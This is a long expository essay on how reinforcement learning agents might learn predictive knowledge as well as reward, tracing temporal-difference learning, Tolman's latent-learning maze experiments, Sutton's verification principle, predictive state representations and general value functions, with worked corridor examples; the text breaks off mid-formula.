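# Predictive knowledge and reward as the basis of what an artificial agent learns

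## Learning from reward and learning to predict, 1930 to 1999

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program, called an agent, can learn by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Reward is a single number that the agent receives at each moment, and the agent's task is to collect as much of it as possible over time. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, published one of the field's central methods, temporal-difference learning, in 1988. He is the main advocate of predictive knowledge. He and a number of colleagues hold that an agent should also learn a very large number of predictions of the form "if I behave like this, I will sense that", and that what we ordinarily call knowledge of the world consists of such predictions.

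Part of the dispute predates artificial intelligence as a field, because psychologists in the 1930s and 1940s were already arguing over whether a rat learns anything in a maze where it gets no food. Later mathematics makes it possible to say exactly what a learner that depends on reward alone would miss.

### Reward, return and value

An agent interacts with its world in time steps. At each step it receives a sensation (whatever its sensors deliver), chooses an action, and then receives the next sensation together with a reward. In his lecture slides *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, Sutton suggests thinking of a time step as about a tenth of a second. He treats reward as a part of the sensation that is special only in that more of it is good. The agent has no other access to the world, so anything it learns has to come from this stream of sensations, actions and rewards.

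A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. To compare policies we need to add up the rewards that follow, and the usual way is to count later rewards for less. This is discounting. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the return from time $t$ is

$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$

A value function is a prediction of the return from each situation, given that the agent follows a particular policy from there on.

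An agent starts in the first square of a corridor of three squares, and its policy is always to walk forward. The first two steps bring no reward. The third step takes it out of the far end, brings a reward of 1, and ends the run. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the return from square three is 1. The return from square two is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because the reward is one step further off, and the return from square one is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. These returns are the values of the three squares, and each one equals the reward on the next step plus 0.9 times the value of the next square.

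That last relation is what temporal-difference learning exploits. The agent does not know the true values, only its current guesses $V$. After each step it compares the guess it made before the step with a slightly better-informed one, made of the reward it just received and its guess for the place where it now stands:

$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,[R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)]$

The term in brackets is the prediction error, and $\alpha$ is a step size that sets how far the guess moves. Suppose the agent currently guesses 0.5 for square two and 0.8 for square three, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. It walks from two to three and receives nothing. The better-informed guess is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, the error is 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22, and the guess for square two rises to 0.522. Over many runs the guesses for the three squares settle at 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The agent improves its estimate for square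 two without waiting for the end of the run, which matters a great deal when a run lasts for hours or never ends.

Learning from prediction errors came into the field from animal psychology. In 1969 Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise predicted a shock, then presented the noise together with a light before the same shock. The rats learned almost nothing about the light. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the standard explanation that the noise already predicted the shock, so no surprise was left to drive learning about anything else. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this into an equation in which the change in an expectation is proportional to the gap between what happened and what the animal expected. As the survey points out, their rule is temporal-difference learning with $\gamma$ set to 0, so it predicts only the next event. It is also purely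 a theory of prediction and does not include actions.

### The same rule with another signal

The $R$ in the update rule does not have to be reward. Suppose there is a lamp over square three, and the agent has a light sensor that reads 1 when it arrives there and 0 otherwise. If we use the sensor's reading in place of the reward, the agent learns to predict the discounted sum of future light. The correct predictions are 0.9 for square one, 1 for square two and 0 for square three, because the sensor has already read 1 by the time the agent is there. The update is computed as before. With guesses of 0.4 for square one and 0.6 for square two, a step from one to two with no light gives an error of 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.14, and the guess for square one moves from 0.4 to 0.414.

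The agent can learn this whether or not there is a reward at the end of the corridor. It can also learn many such predictions at once from a single walk, such as predictions of light, bumps against the wall and its battery charge, each with its own discount factor. Peter Dayan published an early case in 1993, the successor representation, which predicts the agent's future visits to each place. Sutton later used the term "general value functions" for the whole family of value functions that predict any signal over any span of time under any policy.

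A prediction of light gives the amount of light to expect, but not where the agent will be. To predict that, the agent needs a transition model, a learned prediction of what follows from an action. In the corridor, the model would predict that a forward step from square one leads to square two, and so on. The agent can use these predictions to plan. If someone raises the reward at the far end from 1 to 5, an agent with a transition model can calculate the new values (4.05, 4.5 and 5) as soon as it knows about the change. Without one, it has to walk the corridor repeatedly while temporal-difference errors spread the change back towards the start.

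Models of single steps are of limited use for planning when a step lasts a tenth of a second. People plan a trip to the airport in larger units than muscle movements. In 1999 Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh addressed this problem with the theory of options. An option is a policy together with a rule for when to stop, and the agent can treat it as one long action. "Walk forward until the light sensor reads 1" is an option. A transition model for it would predict that if the agent starts in square one, it ends in square three after two steps with no reward on the way. The agent can then compute the value of square one in a single calculation, as 0.9² × 1 = 0.81, the same value it reached before by going square by square.

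An agent can follow only one policy at a time, but it may want to know what would happen under many others. Off-policy learning makes this practical by letting the agent learn about one policy while following another. Suppose an agent steps forward half the time and backward half the time, and wants the values for always walking forward. It can give forward steps double weight, because that policy would take them twice as often, and give backward steps no weight. Christopher Watkins's Q-learning, from 1989, is a famous off-policy method in which the agent learns the value of acting as well as possible while it is still trying things out. Sutton notes in his slides that an agent can also learn transition models of options off-policy. In principle, an agent can therefore use one day's experience to learn about many courses of action it never followed from start to finish.

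### Rats in a maze without food

According to Edward Thorndike's law of effect, from the turn of the twentieth century, animals come to repeat actions that have satisfying consequences. By the 1930s many psychologists treated this as a complete account of learning. Clark Hull, the most systematic of them, held that all learning consists of strengthening habits, or links between a stimulus and a response, and that reducing a drive such as hunger strengthens them. Edward Tolman, at Berkeley, thought that rats learn the layout of a maze and then use that knowledge when they want something. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes how Tolman caricatured the stimulus-response view with a borrowed image, a telephone switchboard that only connects incoming signals to outgoing movements.

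In 1930, Tolman and Charles Honzik published an experiment that people still cite, building on a smaller study by Hugh Blodgett from the year before. Hungry rats ran a maze of fourteen T-shaped junctions once a day. Doors and curtains hid the dead ends, so a rat could discover a wrong turn only by taking it. One group found food at the end every day, a second never found any, and a third found it only from the eleventh day on. Ormrod (2008) explains in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques* that if reward is essential to learning, the late-fed rats should show no improvement before day 11 and should then improve along the same slow curve that the always-fed rats had followed from day one.

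They did nothing of the kind. A chart in UCF Pressbooks' *Psych in Real Life* gives these approximate averages for wrong turns per run:

| Rats | Run 1 | Run 11 | Run 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food every day | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| Food from day 11 | 30 | 16 | 5 |
| No food | 30 | 16 | 16 |

The late-fed rats first found food at the end of run 11, so they could not have known about it during that run. After this one rewarded run, they performed as well as rats that had been rewarded on eleven runs. Tolman adopted Blodgett's term for this, latent learning, and concluded that reward affects whether an animal shows what it has learned, rather than whether it learns.

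The corridor shows why a learner that has only a value function for reward would have trouble producing this result. During the unrewarded days every reward and every guess is 0, so every prediction error is 0 and nothing changes. When food finally appears, the guess for the last square goes up, but the earlier squares stay at 0, because the guess ahead of them was still 0 when the agent passed through. The next run raises the guess one square further back, and the guess for the start rises only on the third run. In a maze with fourteen junctions, the simple form of the rule would need at least fourteen rewarded runs before the first junction had any value. Versions that pass credit back along the whole run are faster, but they can credit only the run the animal has just made, which for these rats included about sixteen wrong turns. An agent that had spent the ten days learning a transition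 model would only need to learn that there is food at the end, and could work out the rest from its model.

It is less clear that the rats learned without any reward. The never-fed rats also improved, from about 30 wrong turns to 16, and *Tell me why* attributes their small improvement to the small reward of getting out of the maze. A defender of Hull could argue that ten days of this mild reward may have built up weak habits, and that food then gave the rats a reason to act on them.

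A neater experiment, by Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt at the University of Iowa, makes that reply harder to defend. They used a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. Their rats ate and drank their fill before every training run, and whichever arm a rat chose, they then moved it to a cage with other rats. Spence and Lippitt later made some of the rats hungry and the others thirsty. On the first trial after this change, the hungry rats mostly went left and the thirsty rats mostly went right. A general strengthening of habits by release from the maze cannot explain the difference, because any small reward from release was the same for both arms.

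The argument continued after this. Simply Psychology's *Latent Learning* describes two decades of rival maze experiments by students of Tolman and Hull, in which neither side won decisively. Textbooks have often presented the dispute as a clear win for Tolman. Robert Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and listed among their persistent errors the claims that these experiments prove beyond doubt that learning needs no reinforcement and that no behaviourist theory could account for them. The other experiment in the popular story has held up less well. In 1946 Tolman and two colleagues reported that rats whose usual route was blocked chose a new alley pointing straight at the food. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* pooled 46 later experiments modelled on that one and found that only a few reproduced the main effect.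 This is a reason to doubt that rats in this apparatus used a mental map to take shortcuts. It does not weaken the finding about late food, which requires only that the rats learned which turns lead where.

Researchers have recently given artificial learners the same test. *Latent learning* (2025) describes mazes that contain 20 objects each. In training, the agent has to find 15 of them on request, and it passes the other 5 many times without ever having to go to them. It is then tested on whether it can go to one of those 5. The paper proposes that a memory of particular past episodes supplies a flexibility that ordinary training of a network's weights lacks. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) reports that a period of exploration without reward measurably improves language models. Whether a machine shows latent learning therefore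 seems to depend on how it learns.

### Links between signals that do not matter yet

Wilfred Brogden found a purer case in 1939. He presented dogs with a bell and a light together 200 times, with nothing of interest following. He then paired one of the two signals with shocks to the leg until the dogs lifted the leg whenever that signal appeared. When he presented the other signal, which had never preceded a shock, the dogs lifted their legs to that too, far more often than dogs that had skipped the first stage. Psychologists call this sensory preconditioning.

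A frightened animal might react to any sudden signal. *'Online' integration of sensory and fear memories* describes a modern version of the experiment, with rats, that controls for this. The experimental group got a sound paired with a light, then the light paired with a shock, and then the sound alone, while the experimenters measured how much the rats froze. One control group got the sound and the light at separate times in the first stage. Another got the light and the shock at separate times in the second stage. If fear simply spread from the light to the sound, rats that had never had the two together should freeze to the sound as well. A related paper, *Integration of sensory and fear memories in the rat medial temporal lobe*, reports that rats with paired exposure froze much more than rats with unpaired exposure, and that the gap was wider after 32 presentations than after 8. The rats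 must have learned the link between sound and light when neither had any value to them, which corresponds to learning the prediction for the light sensor in the corridor example.

For a while, evidence from the brain seemed to favour reward as the basis of learning. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that the firing of dopamine neurons in the midbrain matches the temporal-difference error for reward. The cells fire in a burst when juice arrives unexpectedly, the burst moves to whatever cue comes to predict the juice, and firing dips when expected juice fails to arrive. Later work suggests that this account is too narrow. Yuji Takahashi and colleagues reported in 2017 that dopamine neurons in rats also respond when the flavour of an expected drink changes to another that the rats like equally well, even though the drink is no better or worse than expected. The same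 year Melissa Sharpe and colleagues combined Kamin's design with Brogden's. In their experiment, rats would normally fail to learn that a new cue predicted a neutral one, because an older cue already predicted it. When the researchers triggered a brief burst of dopamine activity at the right moment, the rats learned the link anyway. *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships* adds evidence from sensory preconditioning itself, but it bears on whether animals need dopamine for such learning, not on the more specific claim that dopamine carries an error signal. A surprising flavour may also be mildly rewarding because it is new, which would reconcile part of Takahashi's result with the reward account. Sharpe's result is harder to reconcile with it, because the dopamine burst led the rats to learn a specific connection between two neutral events.

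### What to learn and what to pursue

Sutton's argument for machines starts from the loop between an agent and the world. The agent gains information about the world only through its sensors and affects it only through its actions, so Sutton reasons that everything it knows about the world is ultimately a fact about its own experience. The agent can check such facts itself by waiting to see what happens. Reward alone provides few of them, because it is one number per time step, and in the corridor two of the three numbers are zero. The agent's other signals carry much more information, and each is something to predict. Sutton calls this data free because it comes from the agent's ordinary operation and nobody has to label it.

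In this design, reward still defines the agent's goals. Sutton's slides list the usual complaints that a single number from outside the mind seems too small and too demeaning to represent goals such as raising a family or saving the planet, but he still uses reward to formulate goals. The strong form of this view, called the reward hypothesis, is that all goals can be well thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a received number. What an agent should pursue is easily confused with what it should learn. Sutton thinks an agent should learn about much more than reward, but unlike some others, he still thinks it should pursue reward.

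The Iowa rats had all learned that food was on the left and water on the right, but which way they went depended on whether they were hungry or thirsty. Their knowledge alone would not have moved them in either direction. Edwin Guthrie, a behaviourist critic of Tolman, made much the same point in 1935 when he jibed that Tolman's theory leaves the rat "buried in thought" at the choice point. A transition model of the corridor likewise gives an agent no reason to walk forward until reward or some other kind of goal makes one end better than the other.

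The questions affect each other in practice, because what an agent pursues determines what it observes. A rat that runs straight to the food every day collects very little data about the side alleys. This is a large part of why off-policy learning matters so much to Sutton's programme. While an agent is earning reward, it also has to learn about courses of action it isn't following, using the fragments of them that occur in its own behaviour.

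## Knowledge as predictions a machine can check, 2000 to 2010

Sutton made much of his early case for predictive knowledge in a few short notes from 2000 and 2001. They have little to do with reward; his concern was how to keep a machine's knowledge correct. A machine that knows a great deal will inevitably have some of it wrong, and Sutton (2001) asked whether people or the machine should be responsible for correcting the errors. In practice people did it, because it is easier to fix an error by hand than to build a machine that notices it.

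### Who corrects the mistakes

The best-known attempt to give a machine common sense by entering facts by hand is Cyc, which Doug Lenat and his collaborators started in the 1980s. Its entries are logical statements about symbols. If someone enters that a certain singer is a musician, the program can infer that she is also a person. Koop (2008), in *Investigating Experience*, a master's thesis that Sutton supervised, reports that people had spent more than 900 person-years entering such facts. They also had to keep correcting them. Some errors were typing or classification mistakes, and others came from unstated context. For example, if Dracula is a vampire and vampires do not exist, the program can infer that Dracula does not exist, so someone has to add that he exists in a novel. The program could not check each new fact against everything it already contained or implied, because the search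 had long required too much computation.

Cyc's website also asked visitors to confirm statements. *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)* (Ring, 2021) lists some of them, including that most canes are heavier than most bed pillows and that most hominids are heavier than most lions. Anyone who has picked up a pillow can judge the first statement without looking it up.

Sutton drew the same lesson from the history of chess programs. Many early programs contained rules about what kind of move to make in what kind of position. As programmers added rules, the rules interacted unexpectedly, and the programs needed constant repair. They lost out to programs that search ahead and so test each move against its consequences. *Verification, The Key to AI* (Sutton, 2001) describes levels of this testing. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997,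 could check its moves by search, but people had tuned the formula it used to score positions, and it could not tell whether the formula was any good. The backgammon program TD-Gammon improved its own scoring formula by temporal-difference learning. Neither program had to check its knowledge of what a move does, since the rules of a game settle that. Outside games, being unable to check such knowledge is a serious gap. Nobody can program in the answer to every question like "If I take a bagel to Leslie's office, will she be there?" and keep the answers up to date.

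Sutton used these cases to argue for his verification principle, that a machine can build up and maintain what it knows "only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself". He reasoned that if a system cannot check what it knows, people have to do the checking, and because people can monitor only so much, the system either stays small or fills up with errors. A system that does its own checking avoids this limit, but it can check its knowledge only against its own stream of sensations and actions. Whatever it maintains by itself must therefore take a form that later experience can support or contradict, as predictions do.

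This step is open to challenge, because people seem to maintain plenty of knowledge that they never verify. Most people who know that Springfield is the capital of Illinois know it because someone told them. A defender can answer that this knowledge is predictive too, because it leads you to expect certain words if you ask a teacher or open an atlas. That answer works, but it makes the principle weaker than it first looks, because the atlas relies on other people's checking. Language models have since acquired a great deal of everyday knowledge from text without anyone entering it fact by fact, though in September 2025 Sutton was still asking the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel what "actual knowledge" is.

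### The chair and the doorway

"Birds have wings" is Sutton's example of an entry that a knowledge base cannot verify. Sutton (2001) argued that connecting the symbols to sensors, so that "bird" goes with a certain pattern in the camera image, is only half of what is needed. For example, a robot may steer by a visual routine that recognizes doorways. If it runs into something it had recognized as a doorway, the collision does nothing to correct the routine unless a person steps in, because nothing in the robot connects "doorway" with being able to get through. In Sutton's terms, the robot's knowledge is grounded but not verifiable.

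His remedy is to attach a test that the machine can run itself. A chair detector that only responds to certain images depends on people to say which things were chairs. If the robot also has routines for trying to sit, and can measure how well the sitting went, it can correct its own detector of "sittable things". To test the statement about birds, the robot would need a procedure, such as watching the next bird take off, whose result could count against it.

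Sutton acknowledged that putting knowledge in a form a machine can check takes a lot of work. "There is a book on the table" is quick to write, but even a partial test of it involves the sights and touches of picking up a book. To verify "I can get to the lunchroom by going down one floor", a robot needs routines for finding the stairs, opening doors and coping with a closed stairway, as well as a separate test of whether it has arrived. A planner can ignore this detail when it uses the knowledge, but somebody or something has to supply it before the machine can check the knowledge.

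### Waiting for an outcome

Sutton (2000) had already proposed a general form for knowledge of this kind. A conditional prediction depends on the state in which the agent makes it, the policy the agent then follows, and an outcome that determines when to check it. When the outcome occurs, the agent compares the situation with what it predicted. "It takes me half an hour to drive to work" becomes a prediction made at home, about driving the usual way, and checked on arrival. Sutton compares this to a bet, where both sides agree in advance on what will settle it. Apart from the prediction itself, it has the same components as an option, which is a policy with a stopping rule.

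In his example, you know that if you go to the street corner at 12:00, a bus will come within the hour. A natural way to store this is as a probability for each ten-minute slot, say one sixth for each of the six. If you have waited until 12:50 without a bus, the stored probability for the last slot is still one sixth, although the bus is certain to come by 1:00. If you treat the slots as independent, you even get a chance of $(5/6)^6$, about 33%, that no bus comes at all. You can fix this by storing the chance that the bus comes in each slot given that it hasn't come yet, which rises from 1/6 to 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and finally 1. But that is a complicated way to store a simple fact, and it requires you to specify how likely each slot is, which you may not know.

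Conditioning on an outcome avoids the problem. You can wait for the bus and predict that the clock will then read 1:00 or earlier, or you can wait until 1:00 and predict that the bus will have come. Sutton offers these as two ways of expressing the same knowledge, but the choice of outcome affects whether the prediction can be tested. If the bus never arrives, the first wait never ends, so the first prediction is never shown to be false. The second wait ends at 1:00 whether or not the bus has come.

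Sutton claims that an agent can check any such prediction by following the policy from the given state until an outcome occurs, without a human to interpret the result. One trial may be enough for a deterministic prediction. But if the prediction is that something happens nine times in ten, a single failure shows very little, so the agent has to try repeatedly from the same state. Recognizing that state again is hard for an agent that receives only sensations, because two corridors can look identical and lead to different places.

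### State as a list of predictions

Researchers usually dealt with this in one of two ways. Some assumed a set of hidden states behind the sensations and kept a probability for each, which requires a good model of those states. Others had the agent remember its last few sensations and actions, which fails whenever something important happened earlier. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2002) proposed describing the agent's situation by what it can expect next, using predictions about tests. A test is a sequence of actions paired with a sequence of observations, and its prediction is the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. A list of such predictions is a predictive state representation if it is enough to calculate the prediction for every other test.

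In their example a system has five positions in a row. The action "float" moves it one position left or right at random, and at either end a move off the edge leaves it where it is. The action "reset" puts it at the far right. The agent observes 1 if it resets when the system is already at the far right, and 0 in every other case. Two tests are enough to keep track of this system exactly:

| Floats since the last reset | Chance of a 1 on "reset" | Chance of a 1 on "float, then reset" |
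|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |

No two rows contain the same pair of numbers, so the current pair determines the next one, and a reset takes the agent back to the top row. The agent does not have to represent the five positions. Remembering a fixed number of recent steps would not be enough, because after enough floats the memory contains only floats, while the correct chance keeps falling slowly towards 0.2.

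Littman and his co-authors also proved that if a model with finitely many hidden states can describe an environment, a predictive state representation can describe it with no more tests than the smallest such model has states. In this representation, every other prediction is a weighted sum of the predictions for those tests. The linear version of the example needs five tests, the same as the number of positions, because using only two requires a more complicated update rule. The theorem does not provide a way for an agent to find the right tests or learn the numbers from experience. *Learning Predictive State Representations*, by Singh, Littman and colleagues, introduced the first learning algorithm in 2003, which worked on some tasks but not others.

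The theory leaves out reward because it is about predicting a system, not controlling it. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) reports that such representations cannot always model rewards accurately, and that the best policy under the approximate rewards can differ from the true best policy. This could happen if two rooms look and behave exactly alike but only one gives reward, because every prediction about sensations would be the same in both. The paper extends the representations to predict rewards along with observations.

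### Predictions about predictions

*TD Networks* (Sutton and Tanner, 2004) applied temporal-difference learning to this kind of knowledge. The ordinary method updates a prediction using its own next value. A temporal-difference network can instead use the next value of a different prediction. If one node predicts whether a light will be on at the next step, and a second node predicts the first node's prediction one step from now, then the second node predicts the light two steps ahead. A third node could predict it three steps ahead in the same way. The links that define what each node predicts form what Sutton and Tanner call the question network. A separate answer network computes the predictions.

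They tried this on a row of seven squares in which an agent steps left or right at random and a signal is 1 only at the two ends. One prediction is what the agent would see if it started in the middle and went right three times. A Monte Carlo method, which compares predictions only with final outcomes, learns about this only when the agent takes those three steps from the middle, which happens one time in eight. The network can learn something from a single step right from the middle, by comparing its prediction for "right, right, right" with the next square's prediction for "right, right". After 50 steps of experience, the Monte Carlo method got 53% of the predictions for sequences of up to four actions wrong and the network 17%. After 200 steps, the figures were 11.7% and 0.14%.

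In another experiment the agent could see only the end signal, not which square it was on. It had to use its own previous predictions as its state, as the theory of predictive state representations suggests. The errors approached zero over runs of 250,000 steps, so the agent did learn such a state from experience on this problem. Sutton and Tanner found that the networks did not always fully succeed on other problems with hidden states. In every case, people chose the question network.

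An agent that predicts with one-step actions needs a very long chain of nodes to predict anything far away. Koop describes how E. J. Rafols, another student at Alberta, replaced one-step actions with options. Rafols's agent was in a square room with walls of different colours and could see only the colour of the square directly ahead, which was white unless the agent was facing a wall right in front of it. One option, "leap", moved the agent forward until it saw a colour other than white. After 250,000 steps of training in a room eight squares across, the agent's predictions for "leap" identified the wall it was facing, even from the middle of the room, where it saw only white. What it had learned also carried over to rooms too large to learn from scratch.

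### The ball behind the screen

The idea of a physical object is a harder case than knowing which wall is ahead, and developmental psychologists treat it as a milestone in a child's thinking. In her thesis, Koop split the idea into existence, persistence and permanence, and gave a small simulation for each.

Existence here means only that a thing does not vanish while you watch it. Koop's agent receives a single bit that seldom changes. After seven 1s in a row, it predicts a 1 with probability 0.97. When the bit switches to 0, the prediction falls to 0.40 and then to 0.12. The large error at the switch corresponds to an infant's surprise when a ball disappears. If the bit is random, the agent predicts 0.50 throughout, so a change produces no larger error than a repeat.

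Persistence concerns objects that the agent is not looking at. Koop gave the agent four actions, only one of which looks towards the object, and had it predict what it would see if it took that action. In the run she shows, the object disappears while the agent is looking elsewhere. The prediction stays above 0.9 until the agent looks back, and then drops to 0.23. Permanence concerns objects that something may hide. Here the agent predicts the result of a search in which it tries actions at random until it observes a 1 or has tried each action its allotted number of times. On this account, knowing that the ball is behind the screen means predicting that a search would end with the sight of a ball.

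This is a plausible translation of at least part of what we mean by an object, and Koop claims only that it is a first step. But her agent did not come up with the search procedure or the idea that the result of a search was worth predicting. In her richer examples, where an agent has to tell the letter E from the letter F, she also had to supply the functions that recognize the shapes.

Sutton named the ambition in the title of a 2009 workshop paper, "The grand challenge of predictive empirical abstract knowledge". It is hard for knowledge to be predictive, empirical (testable by experience) and abstract all at once. Cyc's entries are abstract, but experience cannot test them. A robot's guess at its next sensor reading is predictive and empirical, but hardly abstract. Kearney and Oxton (2019), in *Making Meaning*, summarize the programme as seeking to describe the world exclusively in terms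 of sensation, behaviour and time.

### Accurate predictions that foresee nothing

Some of the most searching criticism has come from researchers within the programme. Philosophers have often analysed knowledge as justified true belief, which rules out lucky guesses. In *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, Kearney and Pilarski (2019) treat accuracy as the counterpart of truth and ask what could serve as justification. An obvious candidate is a record of being accurate reliably, not just once.

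Prediction error can be a misleading measure of what a learner knows, because a learner can have low error without anticipating anything. In one trial, two learners used data from a person operating a robotic arm to predict the angle of the elbow joint over roughly the next two and a half seconds. They used the same learning method and differed only in how they turned sensor readings into features. One learner's prediction rose before the joint angle rose and fell before it fell. The other's followed the current angle and anticipated nothing, yet it had the lower error over the trial.

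Similarly, in a place where the weather changes every tenth day, a forecaster who always says "tomorrow will be like today" is wrong one day in ten but never predicts a change. A colleague who predicts every change but raises two false alarms in the same ten days makes twice as many errors, yet is far more useful to a farmer.

Kearney and Pilarski add an argument from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A man drives through a district full of fake barn fronts, happens to look at the only real barn and thinks "that's a barn". His eyesight is reliable for identifying barns in general but unreliable in this district, and no fact determines which set of cases should count. Likewise, no fact determines which period or situations an agent should average its errors over.

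None of this refutes the verification principle, which makes checking necessary for knowledge but does not make a low error sufficient. Asking a sharper question would partly solve the problem within the programme. If the learners had predicted whether the elbow would start to move within the next second, the one that only followed the angle would have failed. But somebody has to think of that question. The criticism is therefore most damaging to the idea of an agent that manages its knowledge alone, because the agent must decide which predictions to keep and rely on, and average error can mislead it. In a later paper, Kearney, Koop and Pilarski use an example from the game Minecraft and propose that the agent examine its own learning process, in particular whether the features behind a prediction are relevant to it. Kearney continued to develop predictive knowledge in a doctoral thesis,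 *Letting the Agent Take the Wheel*.

### The same wall twice

Kearney and Oxton argue that a general value function supplies only the first two of three ingredients of meaning, which they take from the American philosopher Charles Peirce and call sensation, perception and generality. Seeing smoke is sensation, and connecting it with fire is perception. Concluding that there are campers in the woods and not a forest fire takes generality, because you have to apply a general concept to the case in front of you. A general value function relates what the agent senses now to what it will sense later, but it blends all past experience into one expected value. An agent may predict well how soon it will hit a wall without being able to tell that this is the wall it hit ten steps ago.

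That seems right about any one prediction, but it is less clear that it holds for many predictions together. Kearney and Oxton themselves suggest that an agent might reach generality by building models out of predictions, so that it can compare one context with another. Sutton was already considering planning with conditional predictions in his 2000 note, and Rafols's agent told one wall from another by combining several predictions. A disagreement remains about what makes something the same wall. Ring agrees with William James that two things are distinct only if some course of action would lead to different observations. On that view, if no prediction distinguishes two walls, there is nothing further for the agent to know. Someone who thinks there are still two walls will find the predictive account incomplete, however many predictions it includes.

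Kearney and Oxton also point out, without relying on Peirce, that reasoning about objects in predictive terms has proved exceptionally hard in practice, while it is relatively easy for systems that learn from human labels. They call the distance between sensor data and everyday concepts the abstraction gap.

### From a fingertip to a floor plan

Ring made the most detailed attempt to show that the gap can be crossed. He began his paper with Sutton in 2010, had essentially finished it by about 2013, and published it in 2021. The paper describes an imaginary robot that has a camera and a finger with a touch sensor at its tip. The robot can roll forward or back, turn 30 degrees either way, and extend the finger. It has no information about what any of its signals mean, and even the order of the camera's pixels is scrambled.

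Ring builds new predictions on old ones in three ways. A prediction can serve as an input to others, it can be the thing that another prediction is about, and it can be something for a new option to maximize. Take a household robot that predicts whether it could recharge successfully from where it stands. It can learn a way of behaving that makes this prediction as high as possible, and then predict how many steps that behaviour would take. It now has a sense of how far away the charger is, without anyone having given it a map. In the thought experiment Ring repeats such moves through twelve layers:

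| Layer | What the robot predicts or combines | Roughly what we would call it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The touch signal if it extends its finger now | Something in front |
| 2 | Layer 1 after one turn to the left or right | Something to one side |
| 3 | The same for all twelve directions | What is within reach all round |
| 4 | Layer 1 after turning until it faces something touchable | Being next to something |
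| 5 | Steps forward until layer 4 is high | Distance ahead |
| 6 | Layer 5 for all twelve directions | A map of obstacles |
| 7 | How long it can roll with something staying beside it | A wall alongside |
| 8 | Steps to a place where layer 7 is high | Distance to a wall |
| 9 | Steps forward to a wall, in all twelve directions | A map of walls |
| 10 | Short distances to walls on four sides | A room |
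| 11 | Obstacles close on both sides and a room just ahead | A doorway |
| 12 | Which rooms it can reach from which | A floor plan |

Layer 7, for example, predicts how many steps the robot will roll along with something at its side. At each step there is a one in ten chance that the option ends of its own accord, so the expected number of steps can never exceed ten. A value close to ten means that the wall goes on for a long way, and a low value means that it soon stops or that something blocks the path. The robot checks the prediction whenever it rolls along a wall. If we unpack such a layer far enough, we get a long statement about what the robot could do to make its fingertip send a 1.

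Ring argues that the layers help the agent learn more, even if a perfect model of single steps would already contain all of this. Once the agent can predict walls, it can learn to predict rooms much more easily than it could from raw pixels.

The thought experiment is a good argument that predictions about one touch sensor can express what a doorway is, at least for a robot that needs to get around. It therefore counters the objection that such concepts are out of reach in principle. It does not show that an agent would ever learn them. Ring ran no program, and he assumes a learning system that finds any regularity that exists, with enough experience at each layer to make its predictions accurate before the next one starts. A real agent would have to build each layer on the imperfect estimates of those below, and errors in "something in front" could spread all the way up to "doorway". Ring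 also acknowledges a less obvious requirement, that his learner must cope with its own earlier outputs coming back as inputs. The Horde system of 2011, which he cites as encouragement, learned thousands of predictions at once on a robot, but this is not evidence that an agent can learn many layers of predictions, each built on the one below.

Ring also chose every prediction by hand, already knowing what walls and rooms are. Of the countless things a robot could predict about its fingertip, he picked the few dozen that lead to a floor plan. He writes that how an agent could make that choice for itself is "still an open question".

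## General value functions and the robot experiments, 2011 to 2015

By 2011 Sutton had a way to represent knowledge, but he and his students had tried it mostly in small simulated worlds with few predictions. That summer he gave an invited lecture in England called "Beyond Reward: The Problem of Knowledge and Data". It is listed in the proceedings of a conference on inductive logic programming, the study of how programs can learn logical rules from examples (dblp, *21st ILP 2011*). Sutton described intelligence, roughly, as knowing a great deal and using that knowledge flexibly to pursue goals. This made knowledge central, but he thought it was less clear what knowledge is, what gives it meaning, or how a machine can acquire it efficiently. He argued that these old questions have practical consequences, because knowledge-based systems tend to become brittle and hard to change as they grow.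 His answers drew on recent work in reinforcement learning.

The title fits a change of direction at Sutton's laboratory in Alberta. In a progress report, the laboratory (RLAI, 2010) calls it a relatively small goal to learn how to behave and how much reward to expect, and sets out to learn more general knowledge on physical robots. In the abstract of another talk, *Learning About Sensorimotor Data*, Sutton asks whether temporal-difference learning, which had done so well at predicting reward, can be extended to everything else an agent senses. Reward would still define the agent's goals. He writes that the advantages of learning many such predictions in parallel had been apparent since the 1990s, but that technical problems had prevented it "until now".

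### A question in four parts

An ordinary value function answers the question of how much reward will follow if the agent behaves in a certain way. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, let the person who poses the question choose all of its parts. They define a general value function by four "question functions":

- The policy $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$.
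- The termination function $\gamma(s)$ is the probability that the question continues when the agent arrives in $s$, so it ends there with probability $1-\gamma(s)$.
- The reward function $r(s)$ is the number to add on each arrival. The 2011 paper calls it pseudo-reward, and later work calls it the cumulant.
- The terminal reward $z(s)$ is a number to add once, in the situation where the question ends.

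If the question ends at time $T$, the return is

$G_t = r(S_{t+1}) + r(S_{t+2}) + \dots + r(S_T) + z(S_T)$

and the general value function is the expected return:

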